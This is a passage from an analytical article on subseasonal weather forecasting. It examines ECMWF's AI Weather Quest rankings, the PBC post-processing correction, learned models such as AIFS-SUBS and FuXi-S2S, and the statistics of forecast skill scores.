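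$$W^{+} = \sum_{w:\; d_w > 0} \operatorname{rank}\big(|d_w|\big)$$

The ranks add up to 351, so two equally good forecasts would each get about 175. The new model needs about 253, or 72% of the total, for its lead to be significant at the usual 5% level.

| Entry | Class | Significantly better than ECMWF's dynamical model? |
|---|---|---|
| MicroDuet | Post-processing | Yes, for all three variables in both weeks |
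| AIFShera | Data-driven | Mainly for precipitation, in both weeks |
| FengshunHybrid | Hybrid | Mainly for precipitation, in both weeks |

The article's text names the hybrid as FengshunAdjust, but its chart shows FengshunHybrid. The chart is probably right, since FengshunAdjust uses no dynamical forecasts.

MicroDuet passed all six tests, so its result is hard to attribute to luck. But the tests treat the weeks as independent, and a long-lasting influence such as El Niño could favour one method for many weeks in a row. Talib and colleagues also chose the best entry in each class using the same 26 weeks on which they tested it, which makes all three look better than they are. This should have helped the data-driven class most, because they chose from 19 data-driven models and only eight post-processing ones, so it can't explain why post-processing came out ahead.

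The precipitation results deserve less weight than they seem to. ECMWF's debiased rain forecasts had almost no skill that winter, so a model could beat them by doing slightly better than climatology. LPM did so without any training. A significant lead over this benchmark shows that a learned model is useful for rain, but not that it simulates rain better than a dynamical model. Better processing of the dynamical forecast would close part of the gap.

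ECMWF was also more cautious about rain in December 2026, when it announced experimental real-time forecasts from AIFS-SUBS. It wrote that the precipitation forecasts the model had issued since July 2025 were close to the dynamical model's about four weeks ahead. The two statements cover different periods and may refer to different versions of AIFS, so they don't necessarily conflict.

For temperature and pressure, the best data-driven and hybrid entries showed few significant gains. They may still have been slightly better, since 26 weeks is too short to detect a small difference, but MicroDuet's lead was large enough to detect in the same weeks. Loegel, Talib and colleagues (2026), in *AI Weather Quest at mid-year*, concluded that for these two variables the added value of machine learning "remains limited to post-processing techniques".

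### Spring and summer 2026

ECMWF's *Awards Webinars* lists CMAandFDU, SBUHybrid and IgnisNeuralis42 as top scorers for March–May 2026, without giving their scores or ranking them. MicroEnsemble is not on the list.

The winning approach can't be determined from the team names alone. CMAandFDU had entered both data-driven and hybrid models in earlier seasons, and the announcement does not specify which one did best in spring. SBUHybrid, a team of Cheng Zheng and Edmund Chang at Stony Brook University, entered HybridPPx, which is a hybrid model according to ECMWF's *SBUHybrid* page. The webinar page gives no class for IgnisNeuralis42. At least one of the three top teams therefore combined machine learning with dynamical forecasts, so the spring result should not be read as a win for fully learned models.

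MicroEnsemble did take part in some form that season. On its questionnaire for StillLearning, the PBC-only entry, the team wrote that an issue with input data sources had led it to submit "sub-optimal forecasts". The team's answer does not show how many weeks were affected, how much the problem hurt MicroDuet, or whether MicroDuet submitted a forecast every week. MicroDuet must have met the requirement for a full score in the two earlier seasons, because ECMWF ranked it.

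If the data problem was the main cause, the spring result is weak evidence of how good the method is when it works. The failure still matters to anyone who might rely on the forecasts. Researchers can repair a faulty file and rerun an archive test, but a bad forecast issued in real time stays in the record. The team says it aims to make future versions more robust to corrupt or missing data.

Less information is public for the summer season, June–August. ECMWF planned to present the latest rankings at its annual webinar on 24 September 2026. The invitation, ECMWF's *Register for the AI Weather Quest* (2026), lists talks by CMAandFDU, MicroEnsemble and CLINT, a European team from the Climate Data Factory, the CMCC Foundation and the University of Alcalá. The invitation gives no ranking, so these teams may not have been the summer's top three.

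The four seasons also differed in how predictable the weather was, so a higher score in a later season doesn't necessarily mean the model was better. ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results* (2026) notes particularly strong skill during the current El Niño–Southern Oscillation event (a swing in Pacific temperatures) and during recent heatwaves outside the tropics.

According to the same document, the number of models that beat climatology grew over the year mostly because new models entered. After the first season, ECMWF had credited the growth to model development. When it later counted only the models that had taken part in at least 80% of the weeks, the number of skilful ones had stayed fairly stable. Some of the new entries may well be better designs, but the established models did not improve much as a group.

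### Did Envision's Tianji model win?

In October 2026, the Chinese energy-technology company Envision announced that its Tianji weather model had topped the Quest. The available details don't establish that a fully learned model took first place for all three variables. If one did, that would be the strongest evidence yet against the pattern of the first two seasons.

On 21 October, a promotional article, 中金在线's *“远景天机”登顶欧洲权威气象大赛榜首，超长天气预测获国际认可* (2026), reported that Tianji, entered as Arcana, had placed first for temperature, precipitation and pressure among nearly 20 teams in the latest season. It gave no scores and did not name the season. Envision issued a press release on 30 October, 远景科技's *远景天机气象大模型登顶ECMWF人工智能气象竞赛 树立物理-AI融合预报全球新标杆* (2026), whose headline calls the result a new global benchmark for forecasts that combine physics and AI.

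The article appeared more than a month before the autumn season ended, so its claim must refer either to a completed season, most likely summer, or to provisional autumn standings. A provisional lead would be much weaker evidence, because a few good weeks can put a model on top. The article also describes the Quest as covering days 26 to 33, but the week-four window ends on day 32. The article does not mention the week-three forecasts, so it is unclear whether Tianji led at both lead times.

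ECMWF's *Arcana* page confirms that an Envision employee leads the team, which includes members from Tsinghua University, but it doesn't give a ranking. The models it describes are simpler than the publicity suggests. All three are transformers trained on daily averages from ERA5, and the team described their design as "machine learning-based weather prediction". The page mentions no dynamical forecast as input and no correction afterwards, so the entries look fully learned, not a fusion of physics and AI.

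The article also says Tianji uses satellite data and measurements from wind farms around the world, but the team listed only ERA5 as training data for its Quest models. Envision may sell a larger system under the same name. If so, customers could learn little about the product even from a confirmed win for Arcana.

First place for such a model would still be an important result, but judging it would require knowing the size of the lead, the season, and whether MicroDuet submitted working forecasts in the same weeks.

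### How independent is the scoring?

ECMWF runs the Quest, scores the entries, makes the dynamical forecasts that MicroDuet corrects, and enters its own AIFS models. Two of the PBC paper's co-authors work at ECMWF, and one of them is also a Quest organiser. This is a conflict of interest, because the significance test that favoured MicroDuet came from the organisers.

Competitors also advise on the rules. Jonathan Weyn, who leads MicroEnsemble, was on the Quest's advisory board in January 2026. By August the board included Bo Lu, a leader of CMAandFDU, and Weyn's teammate Soukayna Mouatadid.

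There are still good reasons to trust the rankings. The forecasts were fixed before the weather happened, and ECMWF released them publicly after each of the first two seasons. The scoring scripts are public too. Jakob Schloer, who leads ECMWF's competing AIFS team, also co-authored the article that found MicroDuet clearly better than AIFS.

MicroEnsemble doesn't seem to have had privileged access to data, either. The team reported that it received ECMWF's forecasts late and had to prepare all its entries at weekends. It also tried to reproduce ECMWF's evaluation data through the public download service, but its version always differed from the official one "by a significant margin". Other teams reported similar difficulties. This makes the Quest less transparent, because the public scripts are of limited use without exactly the same observations.

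The second year should make the results easier to check and interpret. ECMWF (2026) plans to publish each forecast as soon as the submission window closes, rather than after the season ends, so outsiders can see it before the outcome is known. The leaderboards will show each model's class and add regional scores. ECMWF also plans to add the average of several data-driven models as a benchmark. So far the public tables have compared individual learned models with a combination of six dynamical ones, which gives the dynamical side the benefit of averaging.

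## Do fully learned forecasters still trail when they get the same correction?

MicroDuet outscored every learned model in the first two seasons of the AI Weather Quest. It used both a dynamical model and PBC, and the learned models used neither. Either could account for the win, so the result doesn't show that a dynamical model is the better starting point.

The Quest's categories make it easy to miss whether a learned forecast has been corrected. Talib and colleagues compare post-processing models with data-driven ones, but every post-processing model starts from dynamical forecasts. A learned forecast corrected with PBC would count as data-driven because it uses no current dynamical forecast.

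Unequal correction can also flatter the learned models, as it probably does for rain, where standard debiasing makes the dynamical forecasts worse.

### The missing score

A clean test must score a dynamical model and a learned one over the same weeks, each with and without PBC. Guan and colleagues report all four combinations, but not for the same years.

| Starting model and period | Without PBC | With PBC |
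|---|---|---|
| ECMWF's dynamical model, 2016–2024 | Temperature 0.07 to 0.10, pressure 0.06 to 0.11, rain close to zero | Roughly a quarter to over a third higher for temperature, a sixth to a third higher for pressure, clearly positive for rain |
| ECMWF's dynamical model, all of 2025 | No score | No score |
| AIFS-SUBS, all of 2025 | 0.03 on average | 0.06 on average |

The team ran AIFS-SUBS with 100 members from every odd-numbered date in 2025 except the 31sts, which gives 179 forecasts. PBC improved the forecasts of all three variables in both weeks. According to the April preprint, PBC tripled the skill for temperature in week four and for rain in week three, and doubled it for pressure in week four. The test covers only one year of weather, and the start dates are two days apart, so neighbouring target weeks share five of their seven days.

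The AIFS-SUBS forecasts labelled "without PBC" already include the standard correction, because the team judged them against quintile thresholds from the model's own hindcasts, as operational debiasing does for the dynamical model. The doubling is therefore in addition to that correction, and the model's average bias can't explain much of it.

Guan and colleagues don't report PBC-ECMWF's score on the same 179 dates, which would settle the question. They probably had nearly everything they needed to calculate it. ECMWF has issued a subseasonal forecast every day since June 2023, so a dynamical forecast exists for each date, and the team had downloaded these forecasts into 2026. They had also applied PBC to the 2025 rain forecasts for their flood test. Their code is public, and ECMWF released the weights of AIFS-SUBS in December 2026, so other researchers could make the comparison.

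The real-time results don't answer this question because, according to ECMWF's published questionnaires, none of MicroEnsemble's entries applied PBC to a learned forecast. StillLearning, the PBC-only entry, differs from ECMWF's AIFS entries in both the starting model and the correction, so comparing them wouldn't separate the two effects, which is the original problem.

### Why scores from other years can't fill the gap

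The gap between the 0.06 that AIFS-SUBS reached and PBC-ECMWF's nine-year temperature scores of roughly 0.10 and 0.13 is not good evidence that the learned model is far behind, because skill varies a lot from year to year. Across the three variables, ECMWF's debiased dynamical forecasts averaged a little under 0.06 in 2016–2024, but only about 0.03 in the winter of 2025–26. That difference is as large as the improvement PBC made to AIFS-SUBS.

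Temperature scores are especially sensitive to the choice of year. MicroEnsemble's slides in ECMWF's autumn webinar list PoET's temperature skill for 2024, then the warmest year on record, as 0.19 in week three and 0.17 in week four. Because the thresholds come from the previous 20 years, far more than a fifth of the weeks in a very warm year fall into the warmest fifth. If the warm-leaning odds from the earlier scoring example matched how often each quintile occurred over a year, someone who issued those odds every week, without knowing which weeks would be warm, would have a skill of 0.08.

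The size of the improvement is probably a better guide than the scores. Over 2016–2024, PBC added about 0.026 to the debiased model's temperature skill and just under 0.02 to its pressure skill. The nearest available figure for rain is from autumn 2025, when MicroDuet, whose rain forecast is PBC-ECMWF alone, scored 0.06–0.07 and the debiased model scored below zero. The average gain over the three variables is 0.03 to 0.04, close to the 0.03 that PBC added to AIFS-SUBS. The two models were about level before PBC in the weeks when ECMWF tested both, so the best guess is that they would be close after it too. That guess is uncertain because the gains come from different periods and the rain figure comes from a single season.

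### Was the correction equally good for both models?

Running the same program on both models would not quite be equal treatment, because PBC has different material to learn from in each case.

Guan and colleagues describe computing the thresholds for AIFS-SUBS from 200 values, taken from 10-member hindcasts for one calendar date in each of 20 years. For the dynamical model, they pooled 1,980 values. Thresholds from a small sample are noisy, and with $N$ independent values the noise lowers the expected RPSS of a climatological forecast by $1/N$. For 200 values the loss is 0.005, a sixth of AIFS-SUBS's skill before PBC. ECMWF's own evaluation of AIFS-SUBS used 1,000 values from five start dates, which reduces the loss to 0.001. A little of PBC's gain on AIFS-SUBS may therefore come from the noisier thresholds.

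The small hindcasts could also weaken the correction. Persistence++ learns how much weight to give a forecast from past cases, and for AIFS-SUBS nearly all of those are 10-member hindcasts. The program then applies the weight to a 100-member forecast, which contains much less random noise. Let $S$ be the skill that a perfectly calibrated, unlimited ensemble would have. If chance differences between members are the only error, the best weight for an ensemble of $M$ members is

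$$\beta = \frac{S}{S + 1/M}$$

With $S = 0.06$, the best weight is 0.38 for 10 members and 0.86 for 100. A regression trained on the 10-member ensembles would therefore give the 100-member ensemble less than half its best weight. ECMWF's dynamical hindcasts are similarly small, with 11 members, but PBC can also learn from real forecasts since 2015, which have 51 or more members. Larger hindcasts would presumably help AIFS-SUBS more than the dynamical model.

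Another problem is that PBC corrects a 2025 forecast using hindcasts for 2005–2024, and ECMWF trained AIFS-SUBS on 15 of those 20 years. If the model does better on years it was trained on, PBC will underestimate its errors and give its forecasts too much weight. Small ensembles have the opposite effect. The overlap may matter little, because training covered at most three days at a time rather than extending to week three. Using only the five years that ECMWF held back would avoid the problem, but that is very little data for fitting a correction at each grid cell.

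The settings for rain also differ. For the dynamical model, PBC uses only the raw rain probabilities, but for AIFS-SUBS, Persistence++ starts from the debiased probabilities for all three variables. If debiasing also worsens the learned model's rain forecasts, PBC started from worse rain probabilities for AIFS-SUBS than it could have.

### PBC-ECMWF against FuXi-S2S

Guan and colleagues also compared PBC-ECMWF with FuXi-S2S, the Chinese learned model, on forecasts for 2017–2021. PBC-ECMWF was more skilful in 99–100% of grid cells for temperature, 97–99% for precipitation and 96–100% for pressure.

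FuXi-S2S received only the standard correction in this test. The team took the model's quintile thresholds from 51-member hindcasts for 2002–2016, or 765 values for each calendar date, and did not report a version with PBC. Because the comparison changes both the model and the correction, it can't separate their effects.

The two sets of forecasts also came out on different days. PBC-ECMWF's 522 target weeks all start on a Monday or a Friday, while the 514 for FuXi-S2S start on days that change from year to year, such as Wednesday and Saturday in 2018. This rules out a paired test, in which both models forecast the same weeks, so the team calculated separate confidence intervals. But the start days are never more than two days apart, so each FuXi-S2S week shares at least five days with a PBC-ECMWF week. Over five years, both models were tested on almost the same weather, and the mismatch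 is far too small to explain such a one-sided result.

PBC itself could explain most of PBC-ECMWF's lead over FuXi-S2S. In the nine-year test, PBC-ECMWF also beat the debiased version of the same dynamical model in 89–98% of grid cells, so a model exactly as good as debiased ECMWF would also have lost in nearly all cells. For precipitation, PBC-ECMWF beat FuXi-S2S in 97–99% of cells and debiased ECMWF in 98%.

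For temperature, PBC-ECMWF beat FuXi-S2S in 99–100% of cells but beat debiased ECMWF in only 91–92%. The gap for pressure is similar. This suggests FuXi-S2S was somewhat weaker than debiased ECMWF for these two variables, although the share of cells won is a crude measure and the periods differ.

The comparison shows that a forecast centre using PBC-ECMWF would have had better forecasts than one using FuXi-S2S with standard debiasing, but not which model would do better if both had PBC. The PBC team doesn't seem to see the result as a case against learned models. In their European Geosciences Union abstract, *Bridging the "Predictability Desert"*, they call FuXi-S2S "a strong alternative to dynamical systems" and argue that post-processing is critical for getting the most skill. FuXi-S2S is no longer the best learned model to test, since AIFS-SUBS-ERA5 scored significantly higher in real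 time.

### Tests that treat both models alike

Several comparisons do give both kinds of model the same correction, but a much simpler one than PBC.

In ECMWF's test on 2007–2011, the two models were about equally skilful in weeks three and four. For each year tested, ECMWF estimated each model's average bias from the other four years and removed it.

The Quest allows a similar comparison on future weather. ECMWF compares each dynamical forecast with the model's hindcast climate and applies no other calibration, and it treats its own AIFS entries in essentially the same way. With this matching treatment, AIFS-SUBS-ERA5 and the dynamical model were again about level on average. In its presentation on the winter season, ECMWF concluded that data-driven methods still need development before they significantly outperform its dynamical model, which doesn't mean that they trail it.

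Correlations give a hint of what a stronger correction might do. Suppose a forecast has a correlation $r$ with the outcome, and someone applies the best possible linear correction, which shifts the forecast and stretches or shrinks it. The remaining squared error, as a share of the natural variance, is

$$\frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{Var}(y)} = 1 - r^2$$

Two models with the same correlation $r$ would be equally good after an ideal linear correction, whatever their original bias or the strength of their predicted departures. Peings and colleagues found nearly equal correlations for ECMWF's dynamical model, the fully learned SFNO-HENS and the part-physics NeuralGCM in forecasts of large-scale winter patterns near North America. A linear correction would probably leave these three with similar skill.

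ECMWF's dynamical model weakens the MJO too quickly. A correction could restore its strength, but multiplying by a fixed factor at each lead time would not change the correlation. AIFS-SUBS had its eight-day lead in correlation, for the part of the index based on outgoing heat. The learned model therefore seems to contain information about tropical storms that simple rescaling can't add to the dynamical one. The MJO result doesn't show whether this information would improve odds for temperature or rain after PBC.

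### Should a model trained on probabilities need less correction?

PBC doubled the skill of AIFS-SUBS, even though the model was trained on the CRPS, which rewards an ensemble that matches the real odds, and so might have needed little correction.

The main reason is probably that ECMWF trained AIFS-SUBS on a different task from the one it was tested on. The model has to take 32 daily steps to reach the end of week four, but its training did not penalise it for probabilities that become wrong after the third step.

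The training also scored individual daily maps, while the Quest scores weekly averages. An ensemble can have the right spread on every single day and the wrong spread for the week. If each day has a standard deviation $\sigma$ and the average correlation between days is $\rho$, the standard deviation of the seven-day mean is

$$\sigma_{\text{week}} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1 + 6\rho}{7}}$$

Suppose the real correlation between days is 0.5, but the model's is only 0.3, so its warm and cold spells break up too easily. The weekly spread is then $0.63\sigma$ instead of $0.76\sigma$, about 16% too small. The forecasts would be overconfident about the week even though the odds for each day were right.

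ECMWF's developers report on their Quest page, ECMWF's *AIFS*, that their forecasts were overconfident. The ensembles of both AIFSgaia (their competition version of AIFS-SUBS) and AIFShera vary less than the observed weather, and the team plans to work on correcting the spread. AIFShera forecasts in six-hour steps and was trained on sequences of up to 12 steps, so its training also extended only three days ahead.

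Overconfidence alone could account for a large loss of skill. Suppose a forecast leans in the right direction, but its probabilities depart from climatology by $a$ times the right amount. If the correct odds would have a skill of $S$, the forecast has

$$S_a = a(2-a)\,S$$

A forecast loses about half its skill at $a = 1.7$ and all of it at $a = 2$. If overconfidence were the only fault of AIFS-SUBS, an increase in skill from 0.03 to 0.06 with PBC would mean that the model's odds departed from climatology about 1.7 times as far as they should. The real figure is probably lower, because part of PBC's gain comes from the information it adds from recent weather and the climate trend.

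Developers could instead train a model directly on weekly odds at the lead time they care about. CMAandFDU did something like this with Fengshun, the Quest entry based on FuXi-S2S, but it did worse than AIFS-SUBS-ERA5 except on rain, so training on a score that matches the task is evidently not enough by itself. Forty years of weather contain only about 2,000 separate weeks, which is very little data for a large network that has to learn both how the atmosphere behaves and how uncertain its own forecasts are. PBC has to learn only how uncertain the forecasts are, and its regression has 20 coefficients per grid cell.

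## Why does correction help so much at this range, and what can it not add?

Most of the error in a week-three forecast arises because little of the information in today's weather survives that long, and no correction can restore it. The rest comes from the model's probabilities, which are biased if they are too high or too low on average, and overconfident if they move too far from the historical odds when the model's output changes. These two faults can reduce the forecast's skill by more than the surviving information adds.

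Forecasts for the summer of 2026, western Europe's warmest on record, are an example of lost signal. According to ECMWF's *Forecasting the European heatwaves of May to August 2026* (2026), week-three forecasts captured the general warmth in the west but wrongly extended it to Scandinavia. France had four separate heatwaves. Forecasts for France at week three and beyond grew warmer as the season went on but gave little indication of which weeks would be hottest. A correction could have made those forecasts warmer or cooler, but it could not have added the timing of the heatwaves.

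Overconfidence is also common. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026), which evaluates the learned model GEM-2, reports that physics-based ensembles often do much worse than climatology at long lead times because their forecasts keep departing from it even when they no longer have the skill to justify doing so. Learned models can have the same problem. In ChaosBench, an open benchmark reviewed in *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026), models developed for shorter ranges often did worse than climatology after about ten days.

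### Separating the faults

The Brier score, the mean squared error of the probabilities for one event, can be split into parts that match these faults. Group the forecasts by their stated probability. Let $w_i$ be the share of forecasts in group $i$, $f_i$ their stated probability, $o_i$ the frequency of the event in that group, and $\bar{o}$ its overall frequency, or base rate. Then

$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_i w_i (f_i - o_i)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_i w_i (o_i - \bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

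Reliability measures the gap between the stated probabilities and how often the event happened, so a lower value is better, despite the name. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate cases where the event is more likely from those where it is less likely, so a higher value is better. If the event occurs equally often whatever the forecast, resolution is zero. Uncertainty depends only on the event, and equals the score from always forecasting the base rate. Skill relative to climatology is therefore resolution minus reliability, divided by uncertainty.

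The ranked probability score is the sum of four Brier scores, one for each quintile threshold, so the same analysis applies to it. Siegert (2016), in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, showed that reliability and resolution are both differences between average Brier scores. Reliability, for example, is how much the score would fall if every stated probability were replaced by the observed frequency for its group.

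Reliability also has two parts, where $\bar{f}$ is the average forecast:

$$\text{reliability} = (\bar{f} - \bar{o})^2 + \sum_i w_i \big[(f_i - \bar{f}) - (o_i - \bar{o})\big]^2$$

The squared difference between the average forecast and the average observation measures the average bias. In subseasonal forecasts, much of the error that remains after removing that bias is likely due to overconfidence.

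### An unbiased forecast that does worse than climatology

Suppose a model forecasts an event with a base rate of 20%, such as a week in the coldest fifth. It gives the event a 50% chance in a third of cases and a 5% chance in the rest, but the event occurs in 26% of the first group and 17% of the second. The average forecast matches the base rate, and the forecasts contain some information because the event is more common when the forecast is high. But the forecast probabilities differ from 20% by five times as much as they should.

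Uncertainty is $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$. The other two terms are

$$\text{reliability} = \tfrac{1}{3}(0.50-0.26)^2 + \tfrac{2}{3}(0.05-0.17)^2 = 0.0288$$

$$\text{resolution} = \tfrac{1}{3}(0.26-0.20)^2 + \tfrac{2}{3}(0.17-0.20)^2 = 0.0018$$

Skill is $(0.0018 - 0.0288)/0.16$, or about −0.17. The table compares several ways of correcting this forecast.

| Correction | Corrected odds | Reliability | Resolution | Skill |
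|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% and 5% | 0.0288 | 0.0018 | −0.17 |
| Subtract the average error | 50% and 5% | 0.0288 | 0.0018 | −0.17 |
| Regression on the forecast | 26% and 17% | 0 | 0.0018 | +0.01 |
| Equal average of those two corrections | 38% and 11% | 0.0072 | 0.0018 | −0.03 |
| Regression on the forecast and last week's weather | 34% or 24%, and 25% or 15% | 0 | 0.0034 | +0.02 |

The average error is zero, so subtracting it changes nothing. A regression finds the line $0.16 + 0.2f$, which changes a forecast of 50% to 26% and one of 5% to 17%. The forecast now beats climatology, although it still separates the same two groups of cases. This is the advantage of Persistence++, the regression in PBC, over Debias++, which only subtracts an average error. PBC averages the two, which in this example would leave half of the forecast's excess variation.

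Recalibration alone cannot raise resolution, because it only changes the probabilities assigned to the groups. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that, for a wide family of scores, resolution improves when a forecast is better informed.

Lagged observations, by contrast, add information. Suppose that, whatever the model forecasts, the event is ten percentage points more likely if it also occurred in the latest observed week, which happens a fifth of the time. Each group then splits in two, resolution nearly doubles and skill rises to +0.02. PBC seems to benefit from this. For the 2024 rain forecasts from PoET, the larger neural-network correction, Persistence++ improved skill more than Debias++ did, which Guan and colleagues attribute to recent observations. But Persistence++ also reweights the forecast, so the observations may not explain all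 of the improvement.

The example also shows why correction matters so much in week three. The reliability error lowers the skill score by 0.18 at any range. A week-one forecast that could score 0.50 would still score 0.32 with that error, but a week-three forecast that could score 0.01 would score −0.17, far below climatology.

### Do 20 years of data favour a small correction?

ECMWF's hindcasts cover 20 years, or about 1,000 separate weeks for each grid cell. Every coefficient that a regression estimates from so few cases adds some noise to its forecasts. With $p$ coefficients, $n$ independent cases and a weak signal, the expected loss of skill is about

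$$\Delta S \approx \frac{p}{n}$$

Persistence++ has five coefficients per threshold, so it loses about 0.005 in skill. A regression with 100 coefficients would lose about 0.10, as much as the best temperature skill of ECMWF's debiased model at this range. The real losses are larger because neighbouring weeks aren't independent.

This is a good argument against fitting a complicated formula separately in each cell, but it doesn't rule out large networks. PBC also has many coefficients in total. The global grid has about 29,000 cells, so Persistence++ fits some 580,000 coefficients for a single pressure forecast. A neural network uses the same parameters everywhere on the map, so it can learn from all the cells at once. Nearby cells share the same weather, so the extra examples are partly redundant, but they still help. PoET, with 27 million parameters, improved on ECMWF's raw forecasts after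 training on only 19 years of hindcasts.

#### A neural network trained on 20 years

*Improving Subseasonal to Seasonal Global 2-m Temperature and Precipitation Forecasts* (Mengist and Seo, 2026) provides another counterexample. The researchers trained a network, ResU-Net, on ECMWF hindcasts for 2000–2019 and tested it on forecasts for 2020. ResU-Net is a U-Net, like the core of PoET, with extra shortcut connections that make training easier. It takes 22 inputs from the ensemble average, including sea surface temperature and the winds at three heights, and gives odds for terciles, which are three equally likely ranges. To limit overfitting, the researchers trained ten copies, holding back a different two years from each, and averaged their forecasts.

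| Lead time | Temperature, ECMWF | Temperature, ResU-Net | Rain, ECMWF | Rain, ResU-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 0.250 | 0.470 | 0.173 | 0.283 |
| Week 3 | 0.045 | 0.088 | −0.004 | 0.035 |
| Week 4 | 0.014 | 0.042 | −0.009 | 0.020 |
| Week 6 | −0.008 | 0.031 | −0.012 | 0.017 |

ResU-Net nearly doubled temperature skill in week three, but it added five times as much skill in week one. Correction therefore doesn't necessarily help most at long range. Its gains look largest there in percentage terms because the original skill is so small. (The percentages in the paper's text, 60–80% for temperature in weeks one to three and 30–50% after that, don't match its own table.)

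The study shows that 20 years of data are enough to train a useful network, but not that the network beats a simpler correction. Mengist and Seo compared it with ECMWF's raw forecasts, so standard debiasing might have achieved part of the same gain. They also tested the network on only one year. ResU-Net's maps were smoother and less sharp than ECMWF's, as expected from a correction that reduces overconfidence.

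#### More years, little extra benefit

A shortage of training data does not seem to be the main problem for large correction networks. Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods*, trained two PoET-type networks on ECMWF temperature hindcasts for 1959–2017, about three times the usual number of years. Most of the improvement came from removing average errors, and little benefit remained once Roberts measured each forecast against its own climatology, as standard debiasing does. For one of the networks, week-one forecasts became slightly worse, probably because it had overfitted to older forecasts that differ from recent ones. A longer record includes decades when the climate was different and forecasts had poorer starting conditions.

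The other network used PoET's original design, which adjusts each ensemble member by comparing it with the rest. Roberts trained it on nine members with the fair CRPS, a score that assumes the members are independent. The comparison makes them depend on one another, so training can improve the score by spreading them too widely. The spread came out about 20% too large. In tests with nine members, the network seemed to improve forecasts for weeks two to six, but with 100 members it seemed to make them worse, although that test had only 24 start dates.

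Guan and colleagues trained PoET on ten members and applied it to 100, so their version could have a similar fault, depending on the score they used in training. If it does, some of PBC's gain on PoET comes from undoing that fault.

The evidence supports using a small model to recalibrate the odds. A large network's best chance of doing better is to use information that PBC does not. When Mengist and Seo shuffled ResU-Net's inputs one at a time, sea surface temperature mattered most for land temperature from week three onward. The network may have learned how the ocean affects the land in ways that ECMWF's model represents poorly. But sea surface temperature also rises with global warming, so the network could simply have used it as a sign that 2020 would be warm.

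### How much of the temperature skill comes from warming?

In a warming climate, anyone can beat a 20-year baseline by forecasting slightly warmer temperatures than the baseline every week, because the baseline period is centered about ten years in the past.

Suppose a place has warmed by 0.35°C since the middle of the baseline, and its weekly temperatures follow a bell curve. A forecaster who knows only this shifts the historical distribution by 0.35°C and issues the same forecast every week. If weekly temperatures have a standard deviation of 2.5°C, the forecast has an RPSS of about 0.01. If the standard deviation is only 0.8°C, as it might be in parts of the tropics, the RPSS is about 0.10. That equals the best global temperature skill of ECMWF's debiased model, even though the forecast contains no information about which weeks will be warm.

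*Influence of trends on subseasonal temperature prediction skill* (2022) found that measured skill rose with the share of temperature variation that the trend explained, both in artificial forecasts and in ECMWF's ensemble. This happened even when the forecasts got the trend partly wrong, and the effect was strongest in the tropics. Scores based on categories, such as quintiles, need particular care because the trend affects both the baseline forecast and the thresholds.

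Cheng, Albers and colleagues, in *Influence of Trends on Weeks 3-4 Temperature Prediction*, compared ECMWF's model with two statistical forecasts over 2017–2022, one of which was just the average of the last ten years. Replacing a fixed 30-year baseline with the latest 20 years reduced how much the trend inflated the scores but didn't remove the effect. The models were still better at predicting warm events than cold ones, and the ten-year average did poorly on cold events. The researchers describe a trade-off for developers, in which including the trend raises the score but removing it might produce a model that better distinguishes warm weeks from cold ones.

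Guan and colleagues don't report scores with the warming trend removed, so there is no published figure for how much of PBC's temperature skill comes from the trend. The trend also raises the scores of the debiased ECMWF forecasts that PBC is compared with. But it could still account for part of PBC's gain over them, because Persistence++ uses a climatology that reflects recent warming and can learn how much weight to give it.

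In week three, debiased ECMWF had a Brier skill of 0.07 for the warmest 5% of weeks but little or none for the coldest 5%. Warming would produce this difference but is probably not the whole explanation, because pressure has a similar imbalance between extreme highs and lows and its long-term trend is weak. For the same reason, warming is unlikely to account for PBC's gains in pressure and rain.

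Researchers could settle the question by removing the trend from forecasts and observations before scoring them. Dong and Mengaldo (2026) do this in *S2S-JEPA* for the temperature probabilities from their learned model and ECMWF's. Applying the same test to PBC would show how much of its temperature gain helps distinguish one week from another. The part that comes from warming is still useful to someone who plans from a 20-year average, but they could get much of it from a 10-year average instead.

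### What the corrected odds leave out

PBC gives a separate probability for each cell, variable and week, which is not enough for many decisions. Suppose it gives each of two river basins a 30% chance of a very wet week. The chance that both are very wet could be anything from 0 to 30%, and it is 9% only if the two are independent. An emergency agency with one set of pumps would need to know that joint chance. The separate chances of a dry week three and a dry week four also don't determine the chance of a dry fortnight.

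A forecaster could link PBC's separate odds by using the original ensemble, whose members are complete scenarios. Each member would get a new value that keeps its rank within the corrected distribution. But this would keep any errors in how the model relates one place to another, and five broad categories give little detail for setting the new values. PoET produces full maps, but Roberts points out that its original design corrects each lead time separately. A member's week three and week four may therefore no longer form a plausible sequence.

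Correction also relies on past errors continuing, and warming can change them. In *Underestimation of Arctic warming trends in sub-seasonal forecasts*, Tietsche, Vitart and colleagues compared winter warming in ERA5 and ECMWF hindcasts for the Arctic north of Eurasia. Over much of the region's seas, ERA5 warmed by about 1°C per decade, but hindcasts more than two weeks ahead warmed by less than half as much. The model's error therefore changes by over 0.5°C per decade. An average over the last 20 years describes the error of about ten years ago, so subtracting it would leave today's forecasts more than 0.5°C too cold. Refitting every day helps little if the average still covers 20 years. PBC's published temperature scores cover only land, so this Arctic error hardly affects them, but the same problem can arise wherever a model warms too slowly.

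Learned models can also be biased toward a past climate. In *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate*, Landsberg (2025) found that average temperatures from three learned models resembled the climate from 15–20 years before the forecast dates. In FourCastNet and Pangu-Weather, the cold bias was strongest for the hottest predictions, so subtracting one average error would correct the hottest predictions too little and milder ones too much.

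Model upgrades can also change the errors. ECMWF makes new hindcasts with each version, but PBC also learns from real-time forecasts dating back to 2015, some of which come from older versions. ECMWF upgraded its model several times during the nine-year test, and PBC still improved the forecasts on average, so routine upgrades don't seem to be a serious problem. An upgrade that reversed a large bias would be harder to handle until new cases replaced the old ones.

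Warming may change which signals are useful. *Quantifying the Effect of Climate Change on Midlatitude Subseasonal* describes a neural network that used tropical rainfall in climate simulations to predict mid-latitude pressure patterns three weeks ahead. The network's skill changed substantially in some important regions between the historical and future climates. If this happens in the real atmosphere, a regression trained on the last 20 years could give a forecast too much weight in some places and too little in others.

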